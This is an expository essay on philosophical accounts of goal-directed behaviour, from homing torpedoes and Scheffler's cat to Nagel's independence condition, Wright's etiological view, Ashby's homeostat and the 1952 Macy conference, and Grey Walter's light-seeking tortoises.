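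Taylor points out in this rejoinder that a person does not have to watch himself walk to the kitchen to learn that he is going for a glass of water. This is hard to answer by studying behaviour alone. But his account of belief weakens his case against machines. He used the word so broadly that a man whose chair collapses may be said to have believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. If belief does not require thought, Taylor needed a further reason to deny that the difference between two hydrophone signals is a belief about where the ship is. Daniel Dennett's later proposal, the intentional stance, would allow such descriptions wherever they help to predict behaviour. A different objection, that the torpedo has only the purpose its makers gave it, does not depend on the definition of belief.

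### A cat at an empty mousehole

Taylor's rejoinder also raised the problem of goals that are never reached, which the American philosopher Israel Scheffler developed in 1959 and 1963. In Scheffler's example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but nothing comes out. If there is no mouse, signals from a mouse can't be guiding the cat, yet it seems to be hunting one. A torpedo in an empty sea is in the same position. The 1943 definition explains pursuit well but explains little about waiting or searching.

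Other writers had by then proposed accounts that do not require signals from a target. G. Sommerhoff published one in 1950, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite published another in 1953, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel developed a more formal version in 1961. They relied on two properties, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different causal routes. It is persistent if, within some range, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. These definitions restate two of McDougall's marks, variation of means and persistence, without referring to a mind.

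Sommerhoff described goal-directed behaviour in terms of what would have happened in different circumstances. Suppose the ship is 20 degrees to the left and the rudder turns left. If the ship had been 20 degrees to the right, the rudder would have turned right, and the torpedo would still have headed for the ship. The response varies with the situation in a way that keeps the outcome the same. A gun that happens to point at the ship lacks this property, because it would have fired in the same direction even if the ship had been somewhere else.

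By the same reasoning, the cat crouching at the hole is hunting a mouse if it would go after one that appeared. Scheffler replied that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream, yet nobody thinks it is crouching there to get cream. Its behaviour fits several goals equally well, and this test doesn't show why we should pick the mouse.

Tugby adds a case in which the conditional is false although the goal is real. As the mouse comes out, the cat's owner offers the cat salmon, and it loses interest in the mouse. The cat was hunting a mouse until then, but it would not have caught one. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield considered adding "if no obstacles had been present", but Tugby points out that someone would then have to define an obstacle. A complete list would be endless, and defining an obstacle as "anything that prevents the outcome" makes the account trivial, since it then means only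 that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

These difficulties are less serious for the torpedo than for the cat. The torpedo steers by sound, so it pursues only one kind of thing, whereas a piece of salmon can give the cat a different goal. Even if a torpedo always overshoots and misses, an observer can see that its rudder always turns towards the side that was louder a moment ago. One can therefore define a simple device's goal by the direction of its corrections, without waiting for it to arrive. The cat's behaviour has too many causes for this to work so easily.

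### The pendulum and the independence condition

Taylor's pendulum meets the criteria of plasticity and persistence, and so does a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from any side and returns there after every push. Nagel admitted that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would meet them, and that a concept covering all such processes would be useless.

His general account describes a system by a list of variables and picks out some state *G*. Suppose one variable changes enough that the system would leave *G* if the others stayed the same. The system is goal-directed towards *G* if the others change so as to keep it in *G* or bring it back. His main example was the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If the animal drinks a lot, the kidneys take water out of the blood faster and the muscles change the rate at which they release it. The wider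 the range of disturbances a system can make up for, the more goal-directed it is.

To exclude pendulums, Nagel required the variables to be independent, meaning that, within certain limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. For example, when a pendulum with a one-kilogram bob on a one-metre string is at an angle *θ* to the vertical, gravity pulls the bob back along its arc with a force of 9.8 sin *θ* newtons. By comparison, a torpedo's circuit might set the rudder to half the error in its heading.

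| Displacement or error (degrees) | Pull on the pendulum (newtons) | Rudder angle, circuit connected (degrees) | Rudder angle, circuit disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 2.5 | Any |
| 10 | 1.70 | 5 | Any |
| 20 | 3.35 | 10 | Any |

The two devices behave in nearly the same way, since doubling the displacement roughly doubles the correction in both. They differ in whether the laws of nature fix the correction for a given displacement, as the last column shows. A torpedo 10 degrees off course could have its rudder at 10 degrees, or turned the wrong way, without breaking any law of nature, because only the circuit connects the error with the rudder. A pendulum displaced by 10 degrees cannot have a pull of 3.35 newtons, because gravity and the geometry of the string fix the pull at 1.70. On Nagel's view, the torpedo is therefore goal-directed and the pendulum is not.

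Woodfield objected that while the torpedo is working, its rudder is not independent of its error, because an error of 10 degrees always gives a rudder angle of 5 degrees. Read strictly, the independence condition excludes every working feedback device. Nagel answered in 1977 that the variables need to be independent only apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. That is why the table has a column for the disconnected circuit.

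Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, replied that one can also take apart a bowl. If someone slices off its sides, the marble no longer rolls back, so the balance between push and return depended on the bowl in the same way that the rudder depends on the circuit. Cutting the pendulum's string has a similar effect. Bedau tried several other readings of the condition and found a counterexample to each:

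| What has to be independent | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Any two variables that affect the system | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature |
| Two restoring forces | It admits a steel pendulum with a magnet under it |
| Two restoring forces that also work in coordination | It excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood |
| The disturbance and the restoring force | It excludes working feedback systems |
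| The same two, apart from the balance the system creates | It admits the marble in the bowl |

Nagel's defenders might say that once the circuit is disconnected, the rudder and hydrophones can be rewired, for instance so that the torpedo steers away from noise. But turning a bowl upside down has much the same effect, because the marble then rolls away from the centre. The bowl's shape determines how the marble moves, just as the wiring determines how the torpedo steers. The independence condition therefore fails, even though it points to a real difference.

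The energy question from 1943 seems to capture that difference better. Pushing the bob out to 20 degrees takes about 0.6 joules, and the same energy carries it back. The torpedo's rudder has its own power supply, and the error only controls how that power is used. Requiring a separate power supply controlled by the error would exclude the pendulum, the marble and the steel pendulum with its magnet, while keeping the torpedo and the governed steam engine. It would also exclude the compass, which Rosenblueth and Wiener were willing to admit. The requirement sorts the examples well, but it does not explain why having a goal should depend on having a power supply.

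Bedau proposes that equilibrium systems lack the value that goal-directedness requires. A marble rolling in a bowl usually does nobody any good. But if an animal had a marble and bowl as its organ of balance, the same motion would help it stay upright and would be part of a goal-directed system. He offers value as a necessary condition, not a complete definition. The woodpecker hunting grubs meets this condition because it benefits from finding them. The torpedo benefits only the people who fire it, so Bedau can call it goal-directed only with reference to them. That gives up the claim that the purpose is intrinsic to the machine, which was the main reason for choosing the torpedo as an example.

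### Goals that explain the behaviour

Another way to exclude the pendulum is to ask why the behaviour occurs. In the 1970s the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing does *B* for the sake of *G* if two conditions hold:

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*.
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

Gravity makes the pendulum swing to its lowest point, and would do so even if reaching that point had no further effect. Engineers wired the torpedo to turn its rudder towards the noise because turning that way tends to bring it to a ship.

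Wright's account handles the case of Scheffler's cat. Crouching at mouseholes tends to produce mice, even if it fails today, and cats crouch there because of that tendency. Crouching does not tend to produce cream, so the cat is not waiting for cream, even if it would gladly drink some. This explanation does not involve backward causation, because the tendency existed before this particular cat crouched.

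The account also changes the ranking of the earlier machines. Ellson's pendulum comes closer than the electric dog to meeting Wright's second condition, although only the dog has feedback from its target. The dog turns towards light because Miessner designed it to. The pendulum goes straight to magnet Z on its fourth cycle partly because reaching Z strengthened that magnet on the earlier cycles, so the results of its past behaviour help to explain what it does now. The designer still decided which result would count as success.

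Woodfield argued in *Teleology* (1976) that, in the central cases, behaviour has a goal because the agent wants something and believes that the behaviour will help to get it. The cat at the empty hole has the goal of catching a mouse because it wants one, even if no mouse exists. A machine qualifies only to the extent that it has internal states that function as wants and beliefs. The acoustic torpedo barely qualifies, because its circuit reduces the difference between two signals and nothing in it represents a ship or the result of hitting one. A machine that stored a description of its target and compared possible courses before it turned would be a stronger candidate.

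More recent writers have explained goals in terms of an agent's self-maintenance. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as temporary attractors, states towards which an organism's activity tends to settle, and connect them to this self-maintenance. Nahas similarly argues that a goal has to belong to an agent, and that cybernetics left the agent out. The torpedo is an especially poor candidate for having goals by these standards, because it destroys itself when it hits its target.

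### Physical accounts of goal-directedness

The American biologist Daniel McShea has tried to explain what produces plasticity and persistence. In his 2012 account, a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger field that guides it. A bacterium swimming towards food is inside a chemical gradient much bigger than itself. If it tumbles off course, it is still in the gradient, which can direct it back from wherever it is. The noise spreading out from a ship guides a torpedo in the same way. On this account, a small mechanism can recover from so many different disturbances because much of what directs it lies outside it and does not change when the mechanism is knocked aside.

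McShea also treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The marble in the bowl can then count as a very weak case, since it recovers only from pushes that leave it inside the bowl, and the torpedo can rank well above it. The independence condition no longer has to draw a sharp line between the two. Part of the dispute also becomes measurable, since one can test how large a range of disturbances a system can overcome. But people who say that the marble has no goal at all will reject even a low score, and the measurement cannot decide between them and McShea.

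In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, the physicist Inés Samengo (2017) argues that when many initial states lead to one final state, entropy falls. Entropy here measures how many states a system might be in. If a marble is equally likely to start in any of eight places and always ends at the bottom of a bowl, an observer cannot tell from its final position where it began, and the marble's position has lost three bits of information. The laws of physics do not destroy such information, so it must have passed into something outside the system, such as the heat of the bowl.

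Whether entropy falls therefore depends on where an observer draws the boundary of the system. Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper who lets gas molecules pass from right to left but never back. Looked at alone, the gas gathers on the left from any starting arrangement, as though it wanted to shrink. If the system includes the demon and its memory, the entropy stays constant and the apparent goal disappears. Samengo thus accepts that purpose depends on the observer, which Taylor had offered as an objection. She adds that falling entropy is not enough for observers to ascribe a goal. The source of the order must also be hidden or too complicated to describe, and the goal must predict the system's behaviour well. If the demon worked only some of the time, the statement that the gas wants to shrink would sometimes be wrong.

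## Ashby's homeostat and adaptation as regained stability

A torpedo with its hydrophones connected the wrong way round would steer away from every ship, because its feedback can correct its course but not its wiring. In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could change its own faulty connections. It has to keep each of its four needles near the middle of its range, rather than pursue anything. When the connections between its units drive a needle too far from the middle, the machine keeps switching to other connections until all four needles settle.

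Ashby worked at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, and built the homeostat from war-surplus bomb-control switches, as Malapi-Nelson (2015) recounts in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*. He wanted to settle the old dispute between mechanists and vitalists. Physiologists had shown that the brain resembles a machine in its dependence on chemistry and anatomy, psychologists had shown that it produces adaptive behaviour, and some people thought these findings were incompatible. In *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952), he set out to show that a system can be both mechanical and adaptive.

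### A definition of adaptive behaviour

Ashby defined adaptive behaviour in terms of survival. An animal can live only if certain quantities, which he called essential variables, stay within limits, and its behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there. Blood glucose is one such variable. Below about 0.06 per cent, the tissues run short of energy. Before glucose falls that far, at about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. Ashby rejected the suggestion that behaviour is adaptive if the animal responds correctly to a stimulus, because "correctly" would then mean only what the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do.

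Ashby's main example of learned behaviour was a kitten and a fire. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may sniff at it, stalk it, dab at it with a paw, walk almost into it, or sit so far away that it stays cold. An experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, moving back when the fire burns up and closer when it dies down. The cat's behaviour is goal-directed, with a moderate skin temperature as the goal. Ashby wanted to know what kind of mechanism could turn the kitten's behaviour into the cat's.

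Ashby thought the idea of stability also covered McDougall's guinea-pig, which heads back to its hole whenever someone turns it away. A stable system likewise returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, and Ashby remarked that McDougall could hardly have chosen a clearer example.

In The Bactra Review's *The Self-Made Tapestry*, a reviewer who admired Ashby's work called his definition of adaptation "more than a little Pickwickian", meaning that it uses the word in a peculiar sense. The complaint is reasonable, because a bird that goes hungry to feed its young lets its own essential variables drift towards danger, yet most biologists would call its behaviour adaptive. But the definition has the advantage that an observer can apply it by measuring variables such as temperature, without having to work out what the animal wants.

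### How the four units work

Each unit of the homeostat is a box with a magnet pivoted on top as its needle. The magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. The wire picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's position, and a valve turns this into a current proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre. The current goes to coils around the other three units' magnets and can also go to a coil around the unit's own. Each coil twists its magnet one way or the other. Before the current reaches a coil, one control sets its direction and another sets its strength.

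The water slows the magnets so much that their inertia hardly matters, and each one moves at a speed proportional to the total twist on it. If *x*₁ to *x*₄ are the distances of the four needles from the centre, Ashby's equation for needle 1, in suitable units of time, is

d*x*₁/d*t* = *a*₁₁*x*₁ + *a*₁₂*x*₂ + *a*₁₃*x*₃ + *a*₁₄*x*₄,

and the other three needles have equations of the same form. The number *a*₁₂, for example, gives the strength and direction of unit 2's push on needle 1. Whether the needles return to the centre after a disturbance depends entirely on these numbers.

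An operator can set the numbers by hand or leave some of them to the stepping switch in each unit. Each switch has 25 positions, whose values Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. While a needle is within about 45 degrees of the centre, its switch stays where it is. If the needle goes further, a relay closes and the switch moves on one position every two or three seconds until the needle comes back. Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

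Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. It has ordinary feedback between the needles, and a second, slower process that changes the feedback itself whenever a needle goes too far. He compared it to Jennings's observations of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When Jennings sent a cloud of carmine grains at one, it bent aside, then briefly reversed its water current, then shrank into the tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. Jennings had understood that aimless changes can end in adaptation if something rejects the bad ones. Ashby thought Jennings had given no physical reason why this rejection should happen, whereas in the homeostat the relay causes it.

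### One wrong setting and one right one

Two units are enough to show why some settings fail. Suppose each unit's own current pulls its needle towards the centre with strength 1, needle 2 pushes needle 1 with strength *a*, and needle 1 pushes needle 2 with strength *b*:

d*x*₁/d*t* = −*x*₁ + *a x*₂

d*x*₂/d*t* = *b x*₁ − *x*₂

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 2, and someone pushes both needles 5 degrees to the right. Needle 1's own current pulls it left at a speed of 5, but needle 2 pushes it right at a speed of 10, so it moves right at a speed of 5. Needle 2 does the same. The needles speed up as they move further right, and they reach 45 degrees after about 2.2 units of time.

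A stepping switch now moves and happens to change *b* from 2 to −2. Whenever needle 1 is on the right, it pushes needle 2 to the left. The pair then behaves as follows.

| Time since the switch moved | Needle 1 (degrees) | Needle 2 (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.5 | 37.7 | −8.2 |
| 1 | 8.2 | −21.9 |
| 2 | −8.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

Between the first two rows, needle 1 swings out to about 48 degrees before it turns back. A switch that moved again at once would therefore discard a good setting, so the machine pauses between steps. Ashby pointed out that too long a pause is also dangerous, because it gives a bad setting time to do damage.

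This pair of units is stable whenever the product *ab* is less than 1. Since only the product matters, the machine can compensate for a reversal of one connection by reversing the other. Stable settings are also common with so few parts. If the strengths are random but each needle's own current pulls it inward, three pairs in four are stable, so the machine rarely needs many tries.

### Reversed connections and punishment

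Ashby demonstrated this compensation with two real units. He set the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 by hand and left the return connection to a stepping switch. The pair began in a stable state, and when he pushed needle 2 up, needle 1 also went up and both came back. He then reversed the connection he controlled. This made the pair unstable, so the switch moved, and its first new position happened to restore stability. When he pushed needle 2 up again, needle 1 went down, which showed that the machine had reversed its own connection to match his. After he reversed his connection a second time, the switch had to change three times before the pair became stable.

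An ordinary automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round will increase every roll until the aircraft crashes. An ultrastable pilot would do the same only until the roll was large enough to move its switches. Ashby compared this to an operation by the neurobiologist Roger Sperry, who crossed the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm. The monkey's movements were badly uncoordinated at first, but later became nearly normal.

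Ashby also used what he called punishment to train the machine to move needle 2 in the opposite direction to needle 1. He joined three units, and whenever he moved needle 1 and needle 2 moved the same way, he forced needle 3 to an extreme position. Needle 2 moved the wrong way in the first two tests, and he punished the machine each time. In the next three tests it moved the opposite way, as he wanted. He counted himself as part of the apparatus, since a device that obeyed the same rule could have taken his place. In his terms, punishing an animal means arranging things so that the settings that produce the forbidden response are unstable.

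The punishment only moves the switches on from a setting that produced the wrong response, without indicating which response would be right. IAPCT (2022), an association devoted to a theory of behaviour as control, distinguishes a similar process it calls reorganization, in which unfavourable events make behaviour change, from reinforcement, in which favourable events make it persist. The homeostat therefore uses only the punishment half of Thorndike's law of effect. Unlike Ellson's pendulum, which improved gradually, the homeostat goes from complete failure to complete success in a single step, and Ashby admitted that animals seldom learn that way.

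When Ashby repeatedly pushed needle 1 through the same angle, needle 2 at first swung far enough to move its switch. After its fourth move, the switch was in a position that passed on only a little of the push, and it stayed there. Needle 2's response to the repeated push had shrunk, as an animal's response does when it gets used to a harmless noise.

### Whether a machine can outdo its designer

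The homeostat could adapt to complications that Ashby had not thought of while building it, which gave him an answer to the common objection that a machine can do only what its designer has put into it. In one test, devised after the machine was finished, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The three units in use became unstable, and their switches moved until the units reached a setting that was stable with the fibre in place. When he gently lifted the fibre off, the units became unstable again, so the setting had depended on the fibre.

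To make an ordinary system of a thousand variables stable, a designer must correctly adjust at least a thousand quantities, but Ashby counted about six requirements for making it ultrastable, such as that the switches move before the essential variables reach their limits. He thought this might explain how an animal with far too few genes to specify every connection in its brain can still end up with connections that work.

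His best-known version of the argument concerned chess. Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) lists both a conference talk on a mechanical chess player and an article, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?*, from 1952. Ashby was not interested in a machine that wins by calculating more moves ahead than its designer can. He wanted one that wins by better judgement, and argued roughly as follows:

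1. If the designer supplies all the machine's judgements, they can be no better than the designer's own.
2. The designer can instead connect the machine to a source of random variation, such as a Geiger counter, which will produce ways of playing that the designer would never have thought of.
3. The designer can also make the machine keep the ways of playing that win and drop those that lose. This requires knowing the rules of chess, but not why one strategy is better than another.
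4. Given enough games, the machine can therefore arrive at a strategy better than any the designer could have given it.

Ashby based his idea of a machine that could outplay its designer on natural selection, which produces well-designed animals without a designer. He was right that such a machine was possible. By 1959 the American engineer Arthur Samuel had a draughts program that learned to play better than he did, although it made small corrections to its judgements instead of relying on random trials. Ashby's machine might find a way of winning that he could not have found, but he still decided that it should try to win. His argument also makes the large assumption that the machine can play enough games, when a random search may take longer than anyone can wait.

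### The Macy conference of 1952

In March 1952 Ashby presented the homeostat at one of the Macy conferences, a series of American meetings where mathematicians, engineers, biologists and social scientists discussed cybernetics. Malapi-Nelson quotes much of the printed discussion. Julian Bigelow, who had helped write the 1943 definition of purpose, was the most persistent critic. He said the machine "may be a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what".

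Several people doubted that animals search at random. The zoologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson was not convinced that an ant looking for sugar on a table behaves anything like the homeostat, and saw no sign in animals of its fluttering from side to side. Ashby answered that some sort of random trial is necessary in a difficult situation. The radiologist Henry Quastler supposed that Ashby did not mean random trial was the only way for an organism to reach a favourable condition, but Ashby replied that he knew of no other.

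That claim was too strong. Ashby's own book begins by setting aside reflexes such as coughing, because animals inherit them ready-made. The growth of an embryo is a more serious exception. The Bactra reviewer notes that Ashby's account of adaptation doesn't apply to it, because an embryo has to get things right the first time. The homeostat therefore did not address the vitalists' strongest case, although it did undermine their general claim that no machine can right itself after a gross disturbance.

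Ashby wrote in his diary that Bigelow had insisted random searching had no advantage over systematic searching. Bigelow was largely right about this machine. Its switches step through their 25 positions in a fixed order, and only the values at those positions come from a random source. Ashby himself objected when the engineer Jerome Wiesner described the machine as randomly operated. A systematic search does better only if the designer knows something about where the good settings are, for instance that they tend to lie close together. The homeostat was meant for cases in which nobody has such knowledge.

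The longest argument was about learning. Bigelow asked how the discovery of an equilibrium resembled what an animal does in a maze. The zoologist J. Z. Young thought learning essentially meant that a system came out of an experience with different properties, and he could not see that the homeostat did this. Ashby asked whether an animal that has learned something behaves differently. Bigelow said yes, and Ashby replied, "Well, the homeostat behaves differently." Bigelow then described a box with a ball bearing inside and a hole in the bottom. If someone keeps banging the box, the ball will eventually fall through, and Bigelow argued that by Ashby's standard the box has learned. The mathematician Walter Pitts answered that the homeostat was "a bit better than that".

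Bigelow's example defeats the answer Ashby gave him, but Ashby had a better one in *Design for a Brain*, published the same year. He wrote that a car behaves differently after a crash, which is why most psychologists reserve the word "learning" for changes that make behaviour better adapted. In Bigelow's example, the box is no better at dealing with the next bang once the ball has fallen out. The homeostat's new connections bring its needles back into range after later pushes, so by the standard of keeping them there it has adapted.

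Near the end of the discussion, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch asked whether Shannon's maze-running mouse was a learning device. Bigelow said it was, and McCulloch concluded that the homeostat must be one in the same sense. But the homeostat retains less than Shannon's machine, which can add to what it has stored. The homeostat keeps only its present setting, so if it adapts to one set of conditions and then to another, it has to start again when the first set returns. Ashby conceded this, remarking that a child who learns what two times three is does not forget two times two.

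Ashby found one exception. When he kept reversing a connection, the switches moved until they reached a position that was stable both ways, and then stayed there. But this works only if a single setting suits both conditions, and such settings quickly become rare as the number of conditions grows. Suppose one setting in ten suits any one set of conditions, and the machine needs a second on average to find it. By Ashby's calculation, finding a setting that suits three sets would take about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty would take 3.2 billion centuries.

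Malapi-Nelson thinks the audience had changed its mind by the end of the discussion and was arguing Ashby's case for him. The philosopher Venturelli describes the reception as very sceptical, and reports a further complaint that a mechanism with no structure cannot explain structured activities such as reasoning. In Venturelli's view, the homeostat showed that a machine can adapt. The complaint about structure is an objection to treating the homeostat as a model of how people think, but not to this conclusion.

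### A thousand parts

Ashby himself worked out the most serious difficulty. In the homeostat every needle affects every other, so a setting is useful only if it steadies all of them together. Finding such a setting takes a few tries with four needles. A brain has billions of cells, and Ashby calculated what would happen to a system with many more parts.

Suppose each of *N* variables has a chance *p* of becoming stable in any one second. If they must all become stable in the same second, the chance is *p*ᴺ and the average wait is 1/*p*ᴺ seconds. If they can become stable one after another, with each staying stable from then on, the average wait is *N*/*p* seconds. If they can all become stable in parallel, and each stays stable once it does, the wait is far shorter still. The table gives the results for a thousand variables with a chance of one half.

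| How the variables become stable | Average wait |
|---|---|
| All in the same second | About 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | About 33 minutes |
| Independently | About 11 seconds |

The book's last two figures, 8 minutes and half a second, do not follow from its assumptions. With independent variables, about half succeed in the first second, half of the rest in the next, and so on, so the last of the thousand takes about 11 seconds. Correcting the figures does not affect the argument, because the first figure is still far larger than the others. IAPCT raises the same problem for random reorganization. The changes will stop if they correct the error, but the argument depends on whether they do.

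Ashby argued that a large system must consist of parts that are independent for much of the time. He gave the example of a learner driver, who can barely keep the car straight and swerves towards the pavement when changing gear. With practice, changing gear no longer affects the steering. A system made of many small ultrastable parts can improve gradually and keep one adaptation while it finds the next, which the homeostat could not do. But parts that never affect each other cannot deal with a problem in which everything is connected, so Ashby wanted variables that stay constant most of the time and change only under certain conditions. These would let the parts connect and separate as the situation required.

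He tried to build such a machine, the Dispersive and Multistable System, or DAMS. It used neon tubes, which conduct only above a certain voltage, so a part that had settled could drop out of the circuit while others went on searching. Malapi-Nelson traces its history through Ashby's diary. The design became so complicated that Ashby decided to abandon it and join the parts at random, since his theory implied that the details should not matter. He found the machine exceedingly difficult to understand even when it had only ten valves. He watched and adjusted it for two years, but it never settled into a stable pattern.

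Later researchers made more progress by simulating small networks and choosing their starting points carefully. In 2000 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo simulated wheeled robots that steered towards lights. He had used artificial selection to favour networks that steered well and kept the activity of each artificial nerve cell within a range. If a cell's activity left the range, its connections changed until the activity returned. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, the equivalent of Ashby's reversed connection. At first the robots moved away from the lights, but some eventually began to approach them again, although the selection had never included a swap.

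Ashby had foreseen a weakness in this result. He warned that a system will pursue the wrong thing if its settings change at points that do not match the limits it must stay within to survive. In Di Paolo's robots, a network could have all its cells in range and still steer the wrong way. In 2008 Hiroyuki Iizuka and Di Paolo therefore selected networks that were internally stable only while the robot was approaching the light. This makes recovery more likely, but the designers have to build in the connection between internal stability and success.

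### Whose limits they are

At the Macy conference, Ashby called a needle position of 45 degrees "lethal", although a needle that stays there does the machine no harm. He chose the figure and could have chosen 30 or 60 degrees instead. A cat dies if its body temperature reaches 45 degrees Celsius, and that limit doesn't depend on anyone's choice. Some philosophers regard this as the main difference between organisms and machines that keep themselves stable.

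In a 1953 essay against cybernetics, Hans Jonas distinguished between serving a purpose and having one, and argued that a feedback machine such as a torpedo only serves the purpose of the people who use it. An organism has purposes because it has needs. It must keep taking in material and rebuilding itself or it ceases to exist, whereas the homeostat still exists when its power is off. Daniel Nicholson argued similarly in 2013 that an organism's activities serve to maintain the organism itself, while a machine's serve its maker or user. On this view, the homeostat's purpose is derived from its maker or user, however well it recovers from disturbances.

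Jonas and Nicholson would still object if the machine had to keep its needles within limits to go on working. Suppose an engineer fits a fuse that burns out the valves if any needle stays beyond 45 degrees for a minute. The machine's switching would then help to protect it, a little like the way Grey Walter's tortoises returned to a hutch to recharge their batteries. But the engineer added the fuse, and could remove it without making the machine any less able to keep its needles steady. A cat's need for warmth comes from the same chemistry that keeps the cat alive, so nobody can remove it and leave the cat otherwise unchanged.

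Di Paolo, who had developed Ashby's mechanism further than most, accepted much of this. In 2005 he argued that an organism's goals depend on its producing and maintaining itself, which gives it limits of its own, and on its ability to detect that it is heading towards those limits and change course in time. The homeostat has a simple version of this ability, since its switches move when a needle goes too far, but it produces none of its parts. Recent work, including the accounts by Nahas and by Barandiaran and Rama, takes a similar approach. Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argued in 2024 that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, which an algorithm does not do.

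An animal's limits, like the homeostat's, come from outside it. A cat does not choose its normal body temperature. Ashby held that a species' genes must fix its essential variables and that natural selection shapes the genes. If the homeostat's goal is not its own because Ashby set it, the same reasoning applies to a cat's goals, which evolution set.

Defenders of the self-maintenance view can fairly reply that natural selection has no purposes, so the cat's goals cannot be borrowed from it in the way that a torpedo's are borrowed from a navy. They can also say that the origin of a limit does not matter. A cat that came into existence by accident, with no ancestors, would still die when it got too hot. On their view, the goal is the cat's own because its present existence depends on it. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "own". Neither the cat nor the homeostat has a goal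 of its own if that means that nothing outside the system fixed the goal, but the cat alone has one if it means that the system would cease to exist without pursuing the goal.

Ashby was unconcerned about how easily someone outside a system could change its goal, though this can make the goal seem to belong to that person. He imagined a mobile ultrastable machine that looks for bright places. With a red filter over its light sensor, it would seek red places and avoid green ones, and with a green filter it would do the opposite. He compared the filter with a sex hormone, which makes a simple change in the blood but alters what an animal pursues and sets off very complicated behaviour.

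The philosopher Stefano Franchi, who rebuilt the homeostat in software, thinks such comparisons show how far Ashby was from the people who now use his ideas. They usually treat ultrastability as a step towards machines that act for themselves. In Franchi's reading, Ashby thought of living things as essentially passive. An ultrastable system changes only because something has disturbed it, and it tends towards rest. On this reading, Ashby was denying that animals have any more purpose than the machine, rather than claiming that the machine has purposes of its own as an animal does. He could therefore have accepted everything Jonas said about the homeostat and asked why the cat should be different.

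This position is consistent, but it makes some ordinary behaviour hard to explain. In Ashby's account of trial and error, an organism makes trials only when something dissatisfies or irritates it. Yet a warm, well-fed kitten will leave its basket to investigate a paper bag. Ashby could have said that boredom is another variable out of range. But if he could add a new essential variable for everything an animal does, his definition would no longer rule anything out, and measurements such as temperature would not be enough to check it.

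## Grey Walter's tortoises and what observers read into them

The complaint that the homeostat only reacts to disturbances dates from soon after it was built. William Grey Walter, a British physiologist who studied the brain's electrical rhythms in Bristol, compared it to a cat or dog by the fire that stirs only when disturbed, then finds a new comfortable position and goes back to sleep. Rettschlag's *Maschinenverhalten. Die kybernetischen Schildkröten von Grey Walter*, a study of how Walter presented his machines to the public, reports that he called the homeostat *Machina sopora*, the sleepy machine. His own machines, the tortoises, moved about without waiting for a disturbance, and he named them *Machina speculatrix* because they explored. According to UWE's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*, he built the first two, Elmer and Elsie, between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949. His technician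 Bunny Warren built six others, which were more reliable, in 1951.

Walter could not build a model with as many parts as the brain has nerve cells, so he asked whether the connections between the parts might matter more than their number. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, quotes his reasoning about a brain with only two cells, A and B. Such a brain can be in seven states: neither cell is active, only A is active, only B is active, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other. For a thousand cells, Walter put the number of possible patterns of connection at about 10³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which is roughly the total if each cell may or may not connect to every other. He decided to find out how much behaviour he could get from two cells.

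### One eye, two valves and two motors

A tortoise has three wheels. One motor drives the front wheel and another steers it, always in the same direction, so that the wheel can turn through a full circle. A light-sensitive cell sits on the steering column and faces wherever the front wheel is heading. The shell hangs on a rubber mount and closes a switch when something pushes it or when a slope tips it. Two valves amplify the signal from the cell, and each works a relay that sends current to one motor or the other. A small pilot lamp on the front shows what the steering is doing. Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, describes how the motors respond to light:

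| Light on the cell | Driving motor | Steering motor | Pilot lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Half speed | Full speed | On |
| Moderate | Full speed | Off | Off |
| Bright | Full speed | Half speed | On |

In the dark, the tortoise creeps forward while its front wheel turns continuously, so it moves in loops and the cell sweeps the whole room. When the cell detects a moderate light, the steering motor stops and the tortoise speeds up. The front wheel is then pointing at the lamp, but the body usually is not. As the body swings round behind the wheel, it turns the cell away from the lamp. The steering motor starts again, and the cell may have to turn nearly full circle before it faces the lamp again. By then the body is better lined up with the lamp, and after several of these corrections the tortoise is heading almost straight for it.

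Near a bright lamp, the signal is strong enough to operate the first relay after only one stage of amplification. The relay restarts the steering motor at half speed and the tortoise veers away, so it tends to circle the lamp at a distance.

When the tortoise touches an obstacle, a switch in the shell connects the output of the second valve back to the input of the first, which turns the amplifier into an oscillator. The relays then flip about once a second between their settings for darkness and bright light, whatever light is falling on the cell. The tortoise steers hard and pushes gently for about a third of the time, and does the reverse for the rest. It butts, turns and recoils until it gets round the obstacle or shoves it aside. The oscillation continues for about a second after contact ends, which helps the tortoise get clear.

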